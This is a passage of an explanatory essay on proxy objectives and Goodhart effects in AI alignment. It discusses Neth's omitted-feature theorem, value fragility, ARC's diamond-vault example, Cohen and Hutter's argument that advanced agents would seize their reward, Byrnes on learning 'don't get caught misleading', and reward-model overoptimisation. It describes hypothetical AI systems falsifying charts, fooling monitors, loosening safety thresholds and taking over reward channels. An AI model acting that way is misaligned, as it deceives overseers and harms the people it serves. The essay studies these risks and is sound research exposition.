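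Missing the best possible state is also a minor fault, since almost everything people do misses it. Actual Balance is instead a condition about how the result compares with the starting point. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the example with happiness and beauty, $(2, 2)$ fails the condition, but $(3, 3)$ satisfies it because no feasible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25.

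Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world as it is contains at least some of most things that matter. He mentions Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it was put up. This defence is persuasive for a department whose papers are reasonably original, or for a patient with a mild ache who is reading a novel, but less so for a patient who is fully alert and in severe pain. Designers often build optimising systems because the present state is bad, and Actual Balance is least likely to hold in those cases.

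Actual Balance also depends on what is feasible. If a more capable system had 200 instead of 20 units of resources in Neth's example, maximising happiness would lead to about $(7.64, 0)$. This is better than $(3, 3)$, so Actual Balance would fail, although the best state would be worth 13.3. Whether extra resources can make up for a missing feature depends on how the features combine. If true utility were $x$ multiplied by $y$, a state without beauty would be worth nothing however much happiness it contained.

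Actual Balance nearly restates what it is meant to explain, because the theorem predicts that the omitted features will fall to their minimum and the condition is that this would be worse than the present. It is still useful for showing designers what to check. It requires only that the true utility rank states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states, whereas Compactness depends on the numerical utility values. Neth, who also proposes measures of the loss and some remedies, stresses that all these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the damage comes.

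### Correlated proxies in the same model

The theorem's proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it mentions and that the cost rise with every feature. It never uses the true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers correlated proxies. Suppose the true utility is comfort, $x$, and the proxy is the comfort score, $y$. The proxy doesn't mention comfort, so the system drives comfort to its lower bound. The pain-relief system did this when it put all ten units of effort into recording and none into treatment. Neth suggests that the theorem explains why correlations between a proxy and a goal disappear under optimisation pressure.

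Within the model, a correlated proxy does more damage than a subset proxy. If the objective includes no good-making features, they all fall to their lower bounds, and the system ends in the worst feasible state. Optimising a subset proxy at least produces as much as possible of the features it includes. For example, a system that maximises a patient's comfort leaves her unconscious but free of pain, whereas one that maximises her score may leave her in agony even though the recorded score is ten.

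The theorem does not show that every indicator is a bad target. If the staff could record a high score only for a comfortable patient, a high score would be possible with high comfort but not with low comfort. That contradicts the assumption that lowering a feature always reduces the resources a state requires. An indicator that is a safe target therefore falls outside the model.

### Features that are hard to separate

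The same assumption is open to the objection that good features often occur together, so a system that optimises a subset proxy may have no practical way of sacrificing the features the proxy omits. The system chooses actions, and a single action changes many features at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a cost function that rises with every feature. This assumes that trade-offs exist everywhere, so their system can be expected to find them.

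Suppose the pain-relief system can change only the dose of one drug, with the following results.

| Dose | Comfort | Alertness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Low | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Medium | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| High | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Very high | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Up to the medium dose, comfort and alertness rise together, because pain keeps the patient awake at night and distracts her by day. If the pharmacy does not allow more than a medium dose, maximising comfort also gives the best total. Including more features in the objective also helps. If it counted how far the patient walks each day as well as her comfort, the system could hardly keep her unconscious, so she would be alert for part of the day even though the objective did not include alertness.

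This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about every system, and most of the rows in the table support it. The two features trade off only at the highest doses. But a system that maximises comfort and is free to choose any dose will choose those doses, even though each step up adds only half a point of comfort. Someone who had studied only low and medium doses would have found a strong positive relationship between the features and no sign of a trade-off.

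The protection also does not last if the system gains new actions. If it can give a stimulant as well as a sedative, it might wake the patient for her walk and sedate her for the rest of the day. Even when a named feature really depends on an omitted one, the dependence protects the omitted feature only as far as that feature is useful for achieving the named one. An alert patient can say when her pain returns, so keeping her awake helps a system that relies on her reports. If the hospital then installs the perfect pain instrument, the system no longer needs those reports.

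How far features can diverge is therefore an empirical question about a particular system and its setting. The objection is strongest for weak systems with few controls, and it does not show what will happen after an upgrade.

### Wholes, contexts and extremes

So far, an hour of comfort has been worth the same whether or not the patient is awake to enjoy it. But Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought the object and bare awareness each have little value on their own, but a great deal together.

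Omitting a good from the objective can do more harm when goods form organic unities. Suppose happiness and beauty are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, so that true utility in Neth's example is $x + y + xy$. The state $(2, 2)$ is then worth 8 and the best state 17.7, but the state that maximises happiness is still worth only 4.25, because it has no beauty and the product is therefore zero. A system that maximises happiness now loses nearly half of the starting value, whereas with plain addition it improved slightly on $(2, 2)$. Comfort and alertness may combine in the same way, since enjoying a visit from one's daughter takes both.

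Moore believed that a part keeps the same value in every whole it belongs to, and that any further value comes from the whole. In Dancy's view, called holism, the feature's own contribution can change. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but it is no reason at all if she stole it from a library. Freedom from distress might work the same way. It normally makes a patient's day better, but many people would not think it good if a sedative left a widow feeling nothing at her husband's funeral.

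If Dancy is right, an objective can name every feature that ever matters and still be wrong, because it gives each a fixed weight. Designers can respond by building context into a feature, for example by counting only distress that is out of proportion to its cause. But each repair adds a feature or condition to the list, and a holist will doubt that the list can ever be completed.

Extremal Goodhart, in which very high scores occur under unusual conditions, is a more ordinary problem. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways it happens. First, a simple rule can fit well enough over the usual range but badly outside it, as when someone expects each extra milligram of a painkiller to bring the same relief. Second, a different process can take over beyond some point. For example, opioids relieve pain at normal doses but can stop a patient's breathing at very high ones.

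Better data about drugs would reveal both of these facts, but it would not reveal that a feature's contribution to goodness can change at extremes. Becoming more alert helps a drowsy patient but not one who is wide awake at three in the morning. An objective that rewards alertness without limit gives the wrong result in cases like the second, even though alertness is good-making and the objective includes it.

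Subset proxies make such problems more likely, because a system that drives every unmentioned feature to its lower bound produces a state unlike any in the records. People's judgements about what is good also come from ordinary states.

### Is value fragile?

In a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eziezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving a single element out of human values can ruin the result. For example, a mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. This claim is stronger than the theorem about omitted features. If values simply add up, leaving one out loses only the value of that one. Nearly everything is lost only if the other features depend on the missing one for their value, as when $x$ is multiplied by $y$. That seems plausible for consciousness, but less so for beauty.

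Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a test before deployment could rule out dangerous objectives. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of how close they are to human values, and then let it optimise the world. They call an objective catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's optimising power grows, whatever the starting conditions and method of search. They study three kinds of test.

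In a world with finitely many states, the test limits the share of states that the agent values differently from people. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong value is enough to cause a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and four settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent that agrees with people about the other three settings but gives the crash the top value will choose the crash. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, so the test would have to rule out an error in even one setting in a million.

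In a continuous world, the test allows an objective to differ slightly from human values everywhere, and by more with a low probability. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic objective passes however strict these limits are. The main step is to copy the human values and add a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent's objective ranks that state highest. Random checks would almost certainly miss the spike, but a thorough optimiser would find it.

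The third test is the most relevant to subset proxies because it requires the agent to care about every feature that people care about. An agent that passes can go wrong only in how it trades those features off. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. Assuming that the feasible states are bounded, Cross and colleagues prove that an objective that passes the test can hold human value at or below a given level if and only if some state on the frontier is worth no more than that level. A restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction could therefore still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

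In Neth's example, the harm from weighting happiness and beauty badly depends greatly on the size of the mistake. An objective that values both can lead to $(4.25, 0)$, which is on the frontier, but only if it counts happiness at least nineteen times as heavily as beauty. If it counts happiness only twice as heavily, the system finishes at about $(3.74, 2.74)$, with a utility of 6.47 out of a maximum of 6.64. In this case, naming both features and weighting them badly is much safer than leaving one out.

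Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the objective with the spike as not particularly natural. Maier and colleagues think serious failure is a plausible default, because the gap between proxy and goal can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves free. That is a reason for concern, but the theorems they rely on cover only particular probability distributions, and nobody has shown that real objectives follow them.

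Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to work out how much designers would have to tell a very capable system to make it safe. They consider fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages a power grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but increases the risk of a serious blackout. Designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list.

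They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is what a system achieves if it acts without knowing anything about its surroundings or what people want. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there. The lower baseline comes from a highly capable system that pursues an arbitrary objective and may rearrange the world to achieve it. The information that a safe objective must contain about people's true preferences, in bits, is then at least

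$$\frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The quantity $v$ is the average true reward from pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation, and $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a variable that equals 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. A small $p$ increases the requirement because the system needs a long list of safe alternatives in case it can't achieve the first ones.

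The size of the bound depends on the values chosen. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. To reach an impossibly large figure, Marklund and colleagues suppose that identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of such outcomes. This would require safe outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare among all possible ones.

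The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is achievable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other. Under the second assumption, learning that one outcome is bad teaches the system nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues call this assumption a limitation and prove a version of the theorem in which similar outcomes form groups with the same reward. They argue that the requirement may remain just as large, but this version still treats the groups as independent of one another. Human preferences are much more regular than this. For example, a nurse who learns that a patient should not spend the day unconscious under one sedative can infer that the same applies to another.

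## Rewards, sensor readings and human approval

A system can learn what is good for patients only from the inputs it receives, such as numbers, images or people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, it receives a number called the reward. A hospital may intend the reward to represent a patient's comfort, but comfort affects the reward only indirectly. It affects what the patient tells the nurse, the nurse types a score, and a program converts the score into a reward. The patient's report, the score and the reward are all effects of comfort, so each is at best an indicator of it.

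### The strawberry and the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, works through a similar chain. Engineers want an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The button presses label the examples from which the system learns its goal. The chain runs roughly as follows:

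strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → labeller sees it → labeller judges it to be a strawberry → labeller presses the button

The engineers want the system to learn about the strawberry, but the examples also fit other concepts, such as "an object that makes the labeller think of a strawberry" and "any event that ends with the button being pressed". These concepts lead to different behaviour once the system can act, because a realistic plastic strawberry would satisfy the first and a small robot that presses the button would satisfy the second.

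Labelling mistakes favour the wrong concepts. In Arbital's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about strawberries explains that label, but a concept that covers whatever presses the labelling button can account for the banana peel. More generally, a concept from late in the causal chain that produces the label can account for everything earlier in the chain, including mistakes that a concept from the start of the chain can't explain.

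To see how much a few mistakes matter, suppose the ward has 1,000 records that say only whether a patient was comfortable, and the nurse typed the wrong answer in 10 of them. Suppose also that the system can work out from other information both how the patients felt and what the nurse typed. If its hypothesis is that the reward follows comfort with a 1 per cent error rate, the probability of the rewards it received is

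$$0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-25}.$$

If the learner assumes that the reward follows what the nurse typed, the probability of the observed rewards is 1. A learner that favours simple hypotheses would still choose this one unless it took at least 81 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that the reward follows comfort. If the records contained no mistakes, both hypotheses would fit equally well, and only the learner's starting assumptions could favour comfort.

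The system's own experiments can make the problem worse. To find out whether the label depends on the labeller's opinion or on the button, it could press the button when there is no strawberry. It would get a positive label, which supports the hypothesis about the button. Arbital suggests that the system could instead describe the possible goals to people and ask which one they meant. Another suggestion is to forbid the learned concept from depending on the labeller or the button. Arbital warns that, under this rule, the system's concept of a strawberry might become so complicated that it contains a hidden model of what fools the labeller, though the article doesn't present the problem as impossible.

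A webcam image raises the same difficulty. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that a system whose goal is a pattern of pixels could put a picture of a strawberry in front of the camera. The engineers want the goal to be about one of the causes of the image, such as a real strawberry.

### Evidence and target

A system can use the comfort score as evidence about comfort, or it can take the score as the thing to maximise. If $C$ is comfort and $S$ is the score, it chooses an action $a$ to maximise one of

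$$E[C \mid \mathrm{do}(a)] \quad \text{or} \quad E[S \mid \mathrm{do}(a)].$$

Both systems may read the chart all day and treat pain well for months, but they would act differently if they had a chance to alter the chart.

Suppose six in ten patients are comfortable. An honest nurse gives a high score to nine in ten comfortable patients and to two in ten of the others. The system can overwrite every score with a high one. It also has one dose of painkiller left, which it will give to a patient with a low score if there is one, and otherwise to a random patient.

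| | Honest chart | Overwritten chart |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 62% | 100% |
| Chance that a patient with a high score is comfortable | 87% | 60% |
| Chance that the dose goes to a patient in pain | 84% | 40% |

A system whose objective is the score overwrites the chart because doing so raises the scores. If its objective is comfort, it gains nothing by overwriting the chart. It would have entered a high score whatever the patient felt, so the score is no evidence of comfort and the system's estimate stays at 60 per cent. It would also lose the information it needs to find the patients in pain, so it has a reason to keep the chart accurate even if nobody has told it to.

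This depends on the system having a correct model of how the score came about. If the model wrongly predicted that changing the chart would relieve pain, the system would overwrite the scores to make the patients more comfortable. Making comfort the objective removes the system's incentive to deceive itself, but it can still be mistaken.

Formal work on this idea goes back to the early 2010s. If an agent's utility is a function of its observations and it gets a device that controls what it observes, it can do best by using the device. In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its observations and then calculate utility from the state of the model. Covering the camera changes the observations, but an agent with a good model would infer that the room is the same as before. However, designers have to describe the features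 they care about before the agent has learned the model that is supposed to contain them.

In a 2017 model by Tom Everitt and co-authors, the reward that an agent observes in some states differs from the true reward. If each state provides information only about its own reward, the agent cannot distinguish a good state from one where the signal is corrupt. It can do better if other states also provide information about that reward. On the ward, a system that learned about a patient's pain only from her chart could not tell whether a low pain score was accurate or falsified. It could do better by also consulting a doctor in another room who had examined her.

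In slides from 2026, de Font-Reaulx describes the difference using the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent both learns from reward and pursues it. In his alternative, a hidden quantity $\theta$ determines what has basic value, and rewards are observations that help the agent estimate $\theta$. Information other than reward can then change what the agent pursues. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though she hasn't tasted it.

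Treating feedback as evidence does not remove every incentive to interfere with it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its reward function while already optimising may deliberately push the learning in one direction or refuse to learn. Suppose a hospital ward's system has to pursue whatever goal the consultant names on Friday. It could make its task easier by persuading her to care only about tidy charts. The hospital would avoid this if the system treated her answer as evidence about something it could not change, such as what the patients needed on Monday. An answer that the system had influenced would then be weaker evidence.

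### Pointing at things people cannot observe

Even if comfort should be the objective, designers still have to tell a machine what comfort is. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is difficult because people value states of the world, most of which they never observe. He imagines an AI system that learns a user's values by showing the user pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking of those worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. The user probably won't notice it in the pictures, and so will rank that world as highly as the others. If the user notices it, perhaps because one picture shows a news broadcast about mass graves, the system may learn only that the user dislikes genocides that reach the news.

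Wentworth models a person as an agent who chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[u(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(a)],$$

where $X$ is the list of variables in her own model of the world. Most of these are latent variables, meaning that she infers them and doesn't observe them directly. She sees light and infers a tree, or sees a smile and infers that someone is happy. The expectation is her estimate of how good things will be. What she wants to be high is $u(X)$ itself, so tricking her into a better estimate doesn't give her what she wants.

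A person may value things she will never estimate. Wentworth's examples include the happiness of people he will never meet or think about. If nothing he does can affect them, a system that learned his values only from his behaviour would have no evidence of how much he values their happiness.

Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because people cannot work out all the consequences of an action and their beliefs about the world may be wrong. They might not even have the concepts to describe what the system proposes, just as an ancient Greek would have lacked the concepts to describe genetic engineering.

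The variables also belong to the person's model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to them. For example, someone could want ghosts to be happy. A system that adopts her model will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain no ghosts for her utility function to refer to. The pointers problem is to identify what in the world, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to.

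Ghosts are an extreme case, and Wentworth thinks many variables do correspond to something. Even an alien with very different concepts could recognise trees as a repeated pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. Pain is probably more like trees than ghosts. Representing pain would help a system predict patients' heart rates, sleep and requests for medicine, although a doctor might not recognise the representation.

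### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, meaning information that a system represents internally and uses in its predictions but that people can't read off. In ARC's main example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the video will look as it would if the diamond were safe.

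The system may still represent the theft, because it may have to keep track of the thief, the picture and the empty pedestal to predict what the camera will show over the next minute. The owner could learn the truth if she could get an honest answer to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

One way to get answers is to train an additional component, called a reporter, on cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter could pass this training. The first, which ARC calls the direct translator, finds the part of the system's model that represents the diamond and reports its contents. The second, the human simulator, calculates what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers as long as people's answers in training are correct. When the thief uses the picture, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

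The human simulator has the same advantage as the concept of pressing the button. If people answered some training questions wrongly, it can reproduce their mistakes, while the direct translator is penalised for answering those questions correctly. Rewarding simpler reporters would help if translation were simpler than simulation. But ARC points out that it might not be, because the system could represent the vault so differently from a person that translation would be very complicated.

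ARC looked for methods that would work even in the worst case, so its counterexamples show what could go wrong, not what usually happens. A system trained largely on human writing may represent many things in ways that are easy to translate. But the example does show that better video prediction cannot solve the problem, because both reporters can use the same excellent model of the vault but report different variables.

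### Would an advanced system take over its own reward?

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would probably seize control of the process that rewards it. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

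One thought experiment rules out the problem of a badly chosen proxy. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the camera, and an agent receives it as its reward. Two models explain every reward the agent has received: in the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The argument that the agent will end up acting on the proximal model has six assumptions.

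The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns points and then use that knowledge.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with this account of what training produces. In his view, reward changes a system during training, but the trained system need not pursue reward or even represent it. If a robot receives a reward after picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever processes recognised the rubbish and picked it up. The robot may then seek out rubbish without having any goal about reward. One of Cohen's interviewers compares this to breeding dogs. A breeder who always chooses the dog that does a task best will get dogs that are good at the task, but the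 dogs learn nothing about the breeder's choices. If Turner is right, a ward system rewarded for relieving pain could end up with the objective of relieving pain, and a falsified chart would not serve that objective.

Cohen replies that an agent playing a series of new games must treat some observation as information about its goal, because otherwise it couldn't find out what the goal is. That observation, which might be a score on a screen or a user saying "perfect", has physical causes, so the agent can interfere with it. He also doubts that a system could become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it.

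The two sides draw different lessons from evolution, which selected people for having descendants but did not make most of them pursue that goal. Cohen thinks this is partly because evolution is slow and can act only on lives people have actually lived. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a system on imagined cases. Turner thinks a better comparison is the way each person's brain turns rewards into values. That process has happened billions of times, and he thinks the resulting values are not simply a desire for reward.

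Turner is right that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue reward. Cohen accepts that a chess program may in effect just aim to win. In his terms, such a program is certain of the distal model. They therefore disagree about how strongly a more general system would favour that model, which is the subject of a later assumption.

Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Suppose it gives the proximal model a probability $q$, expects to collect $N$ more rewards, and could gain $g$ on each by controlling the signal if that model is true. A test that costs $c$ is roughly worth making if

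$$q \times g \times N > c.$$

If $q$ is 0.01, $g$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 1, an agent with a million rewards ahead of it can expect to gain about 1,000, so it should run the test. If it has only five rewards left, the expected gain is 0.005, which is less than $c$, so it should not. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption by acting on the worst case among plausible models, but he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

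The third assumption is that the agent does not start out believing the distal model is far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen says this assumption fails in chess, because "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than a model that includes the planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game. If $q$ were one in a billion, even the agent with a million rewards ahead of it would expect to gain only 0.0001 from a test. But an agent that works with computers and cameras has to represent them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

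An interviewer suggests giving the agent practice cases where somebody holds a piece of paper in front of the camera and tells the agent to ignore the reward. Cohen replies that this teaching would also have to arrive through a signal, perhaps from a button. The agent could then adopt the model that its reward is the number the camera records unless somebody presses the button. That model is slightly more complicated than the earlier one, but it still isn't about the world. He thinks it is worth investigating whether many such complications could make the agent ignore the proximal model.

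*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a reason to think the answer depends on when learning stops. It considers a future AI system that learns as Byrnes thinks brains do, with one algorithm learning about the world and another adjusting the system's desires to predict reward. The longer the second algorithm runs, the better the desires fit the reward, including its errors. If human feedback is part of the reward, a close enough fit could lead the system to force people to give favourable feedback. Byrnes calls this excessive fitting over-sculpting.

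One response is to stop adjusting the desires once they look right. Byrnes thinks this could help, but it leads to under-sculpting. The remaining desires are hard to predict because they depend on which ones the system happened to acquire first. They also depend on concepts with fuzzy edges, such as "human flourishing", which the system may apply to a new situation in a way no person would. A reader of his post replies that current language models can already reason in some detail about unfamiliar moral cases, so their concepts may extend better than Byrnes expects.

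Stopping early also assumes that the system learns the intended desire first. Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the system to learn the second rule first, because people are visibly annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

People seem to avoid over-sculpting in some areas by learning selectively. On Byrnes's account, they learn compassion in the presence of others and don't unlearn it when others are absent, so most people don't gradually discover that they can betray distant friends without consequences. A system might also protect its own desires, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. If its objective is patients' comfort, it might avoid opportunities to tamper with the chart so that it won't come to want high scores.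 This strategy would be equally effective at preserving a bad desire.

Cohen's fourth assumption is that the agent gives up little reward by experimenting. His agent can test the distal model just by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will then equal the number on the paper, which refutes the model. A chess program can't run a comparable experiment because it can only move pieces. For an agent that maximises only the next few rewards, even a short test may sacrifice too much reward.

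The last two assumptions are that the agent has some way to gain lasting control of its reward, and that it can defeat people who try to stop it. Cohen argues that an agent with long-term goals would never consider its reward safe enough. It would use more energy, for instance to deflect comets, if doing so raised the probability of perfect rewards from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, whereas people would want some of that energy to grow food. He also doesn't think that other advanced agents would protect people, because the first agent could offer to secure their rewards too. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner.

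That conclusion requires all six assumptions to hold. If each had a probability of 0.8 and they were independent, the chance that they all held would be about 26 per cent. They are probably not independent, because a very capable agent would make several of them more likely. Designers can also make some of them false, for example by limiting how far ahead an agent plans.

A system can tamper with its reward without defeating humanity. Cohen doubts that weaker agents would tamper in any obvious way, because people would switch them off. This is reasonable for an agent that covers a camera. But a hospital system that moves every assessment to the hour after a dose appears only to have changed the schedule, so nobody may think to switch it off.

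### Is approval part of what makes an outcome good?

When people judge a system's outputs, their approval is the last step before the reward. Training a system to obtain approval would be less of a mistake if approval were itself good-making. People often use "satisfying someone" to mean any of three different things. A patient may approve of her care, she may say or show by her choices that she prefers it, or the care may in fact be as she prefers.

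Approval normally results from what a person believes. A patient who sees a falsified chart may approve of treatment that is harming her, but her approval does not make the treatment any better. Sometimes approval itself helps make an outcome good. A daughter may want her father to admire her first novel, so his admiration is part of what makes the evening good for her. But she wants him to have read it and to mean what he says. Consent to an operation matters in a similar way, and it counts for little if the surgeon obtained it by lying. In these cases approval makes the outcome better only under certain conditions, and an optimiser that can get approval more easily by flattery or deception will violate those conditions.

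Preference theories of welfare, which are the desire theories from the debate about the experience machine, hold instead that it matters whether a person really gets what she wants. The economist John Harsanyi defended a version on which a person's own preferences are the final standard of what is good for her. If a patient wants to be awake and free of pain, her preference is satisfied when she is both. A false report that she is free of pain does not satisfy it, even if she is pleased to hear it. On these theories, preference satisfaction is therefore a good-making feature, but the patient's approval, questionnaire answers and choices between treatments are still indicators of it.

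The simplest version of the theory has awkward consequences. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who has a serious illness. He hopes she recovers, then never hears of her again. Years later she recovers, but it seems odd to say this makes his life better. A patient may also want a drug because she wrongly believes it is harmless. Harsanyi counted only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This makes the theory more plausible, but nobody can observe such preferences directly, so a system would have to infer them from even less direct evidence.

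A powerful system could also satisfy preferences by changing them. Suppose a patient wants a comfort level of 9 and is at 6. The system can treat her pain, or it can persuade her that 6 is as much as anyone should want. Either would satisfy her preference. Designers could fix the target at what she wanted before the system intervened, but then the system would ignore her if she changed her mind after an honest talk with her doctor. Deciding which changes of preference are acceptable seems to require a standard other than preference satisfaction.

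*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Suppose that a patient prefers a low dose because she wants to be awake when her daughter visits. On the paper's account, her preference results from reasons such as the value of the visit. If those reasons also explain why the low dose is good, her preference is only an indicator that it is good, although a very good indicator. A preference theorist would say instead that the visit is good for her because she wants it. The two views recommend the same dose here, but they can give different recommendations when a preference is badly informed or somebody has manipulated it.

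Their criticism applies more directly to the way AI developers learn preferences. Many methods assume that a person chooses option $c$ with a probability that rises with its utility,

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, E[U(c)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If one of two replies is better by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, she picks it about 73 per cent of the time. A learning algorithm reasons backwards from her choices to her utilities. But the formula gives the same probabilities if we reverse the sign of both $\beta$ and $U$, so the same choices would fit a person who reliably picks what she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out hypotheses like this. Developers have to assume something about how choices are related to values before they can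 treat choices as evidence.

They also doubt that a single number can represent everything a person values. A patient may have no preference between being alert with some pain and being drowsy without it. If she were exactly indifferent, a slight reduction in the pain would make her choose to be alert, but she may still be undecided after the reduction. Utilities cannot represent this, because the original two options would need equal utilities, and being alert with less pain would then have a higher utility than being drowsy.

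Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A hospital system would then have duties to patients that a single patient's approval could not cancel, as a nurse does. Someone who accepts a preference theory of welfare could still agree, because a theory of what makes lives go well does not imply that a machine should maximise the preferences people report. The hospital would still need to check whether its system met the standard, and an inspector's rating would be an indicator of that too.

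## What trained AI systems do with indicators

Much like the hospital, developers who train language models want helpful answers and working programs, but they train and test their models on scores, ratings and software tests. Since 2022, several groups have measured what happens to the good as such indicators rise. This requires a separate measure of the good, which is usually another indicator, so it is often unclear whether an indicator rose without the good, selection favoured errors in the score, or the score left out something that matters.

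### Learned scores

A reward model's score is an indicator of how good an answer is. Using people to test how hard one can safely optimise this score would take a very large number of judgements, because they would have to judge answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. The smaller models' scores served as proxies for the gold score.

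Gao and colleagues then optimised the proxy scores by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

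Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation erodes it, with different values for each method. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and is still 1.16 with 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

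Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model's mistakes much sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

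Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot by themselves explain the fall. Gao and colleagues expect that most of it comes from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to credit length, and optimisation will then lengthen answers past the point where this helps. They had seen models write overlong answers in similar experiments. In that case an indicator, length, rises without the good. But the reward model may also have ignored some feature that matters, such as brevity, which would make this a case of omission. The experiment did not separate these causes, so it does not show how much of the fall each explains.

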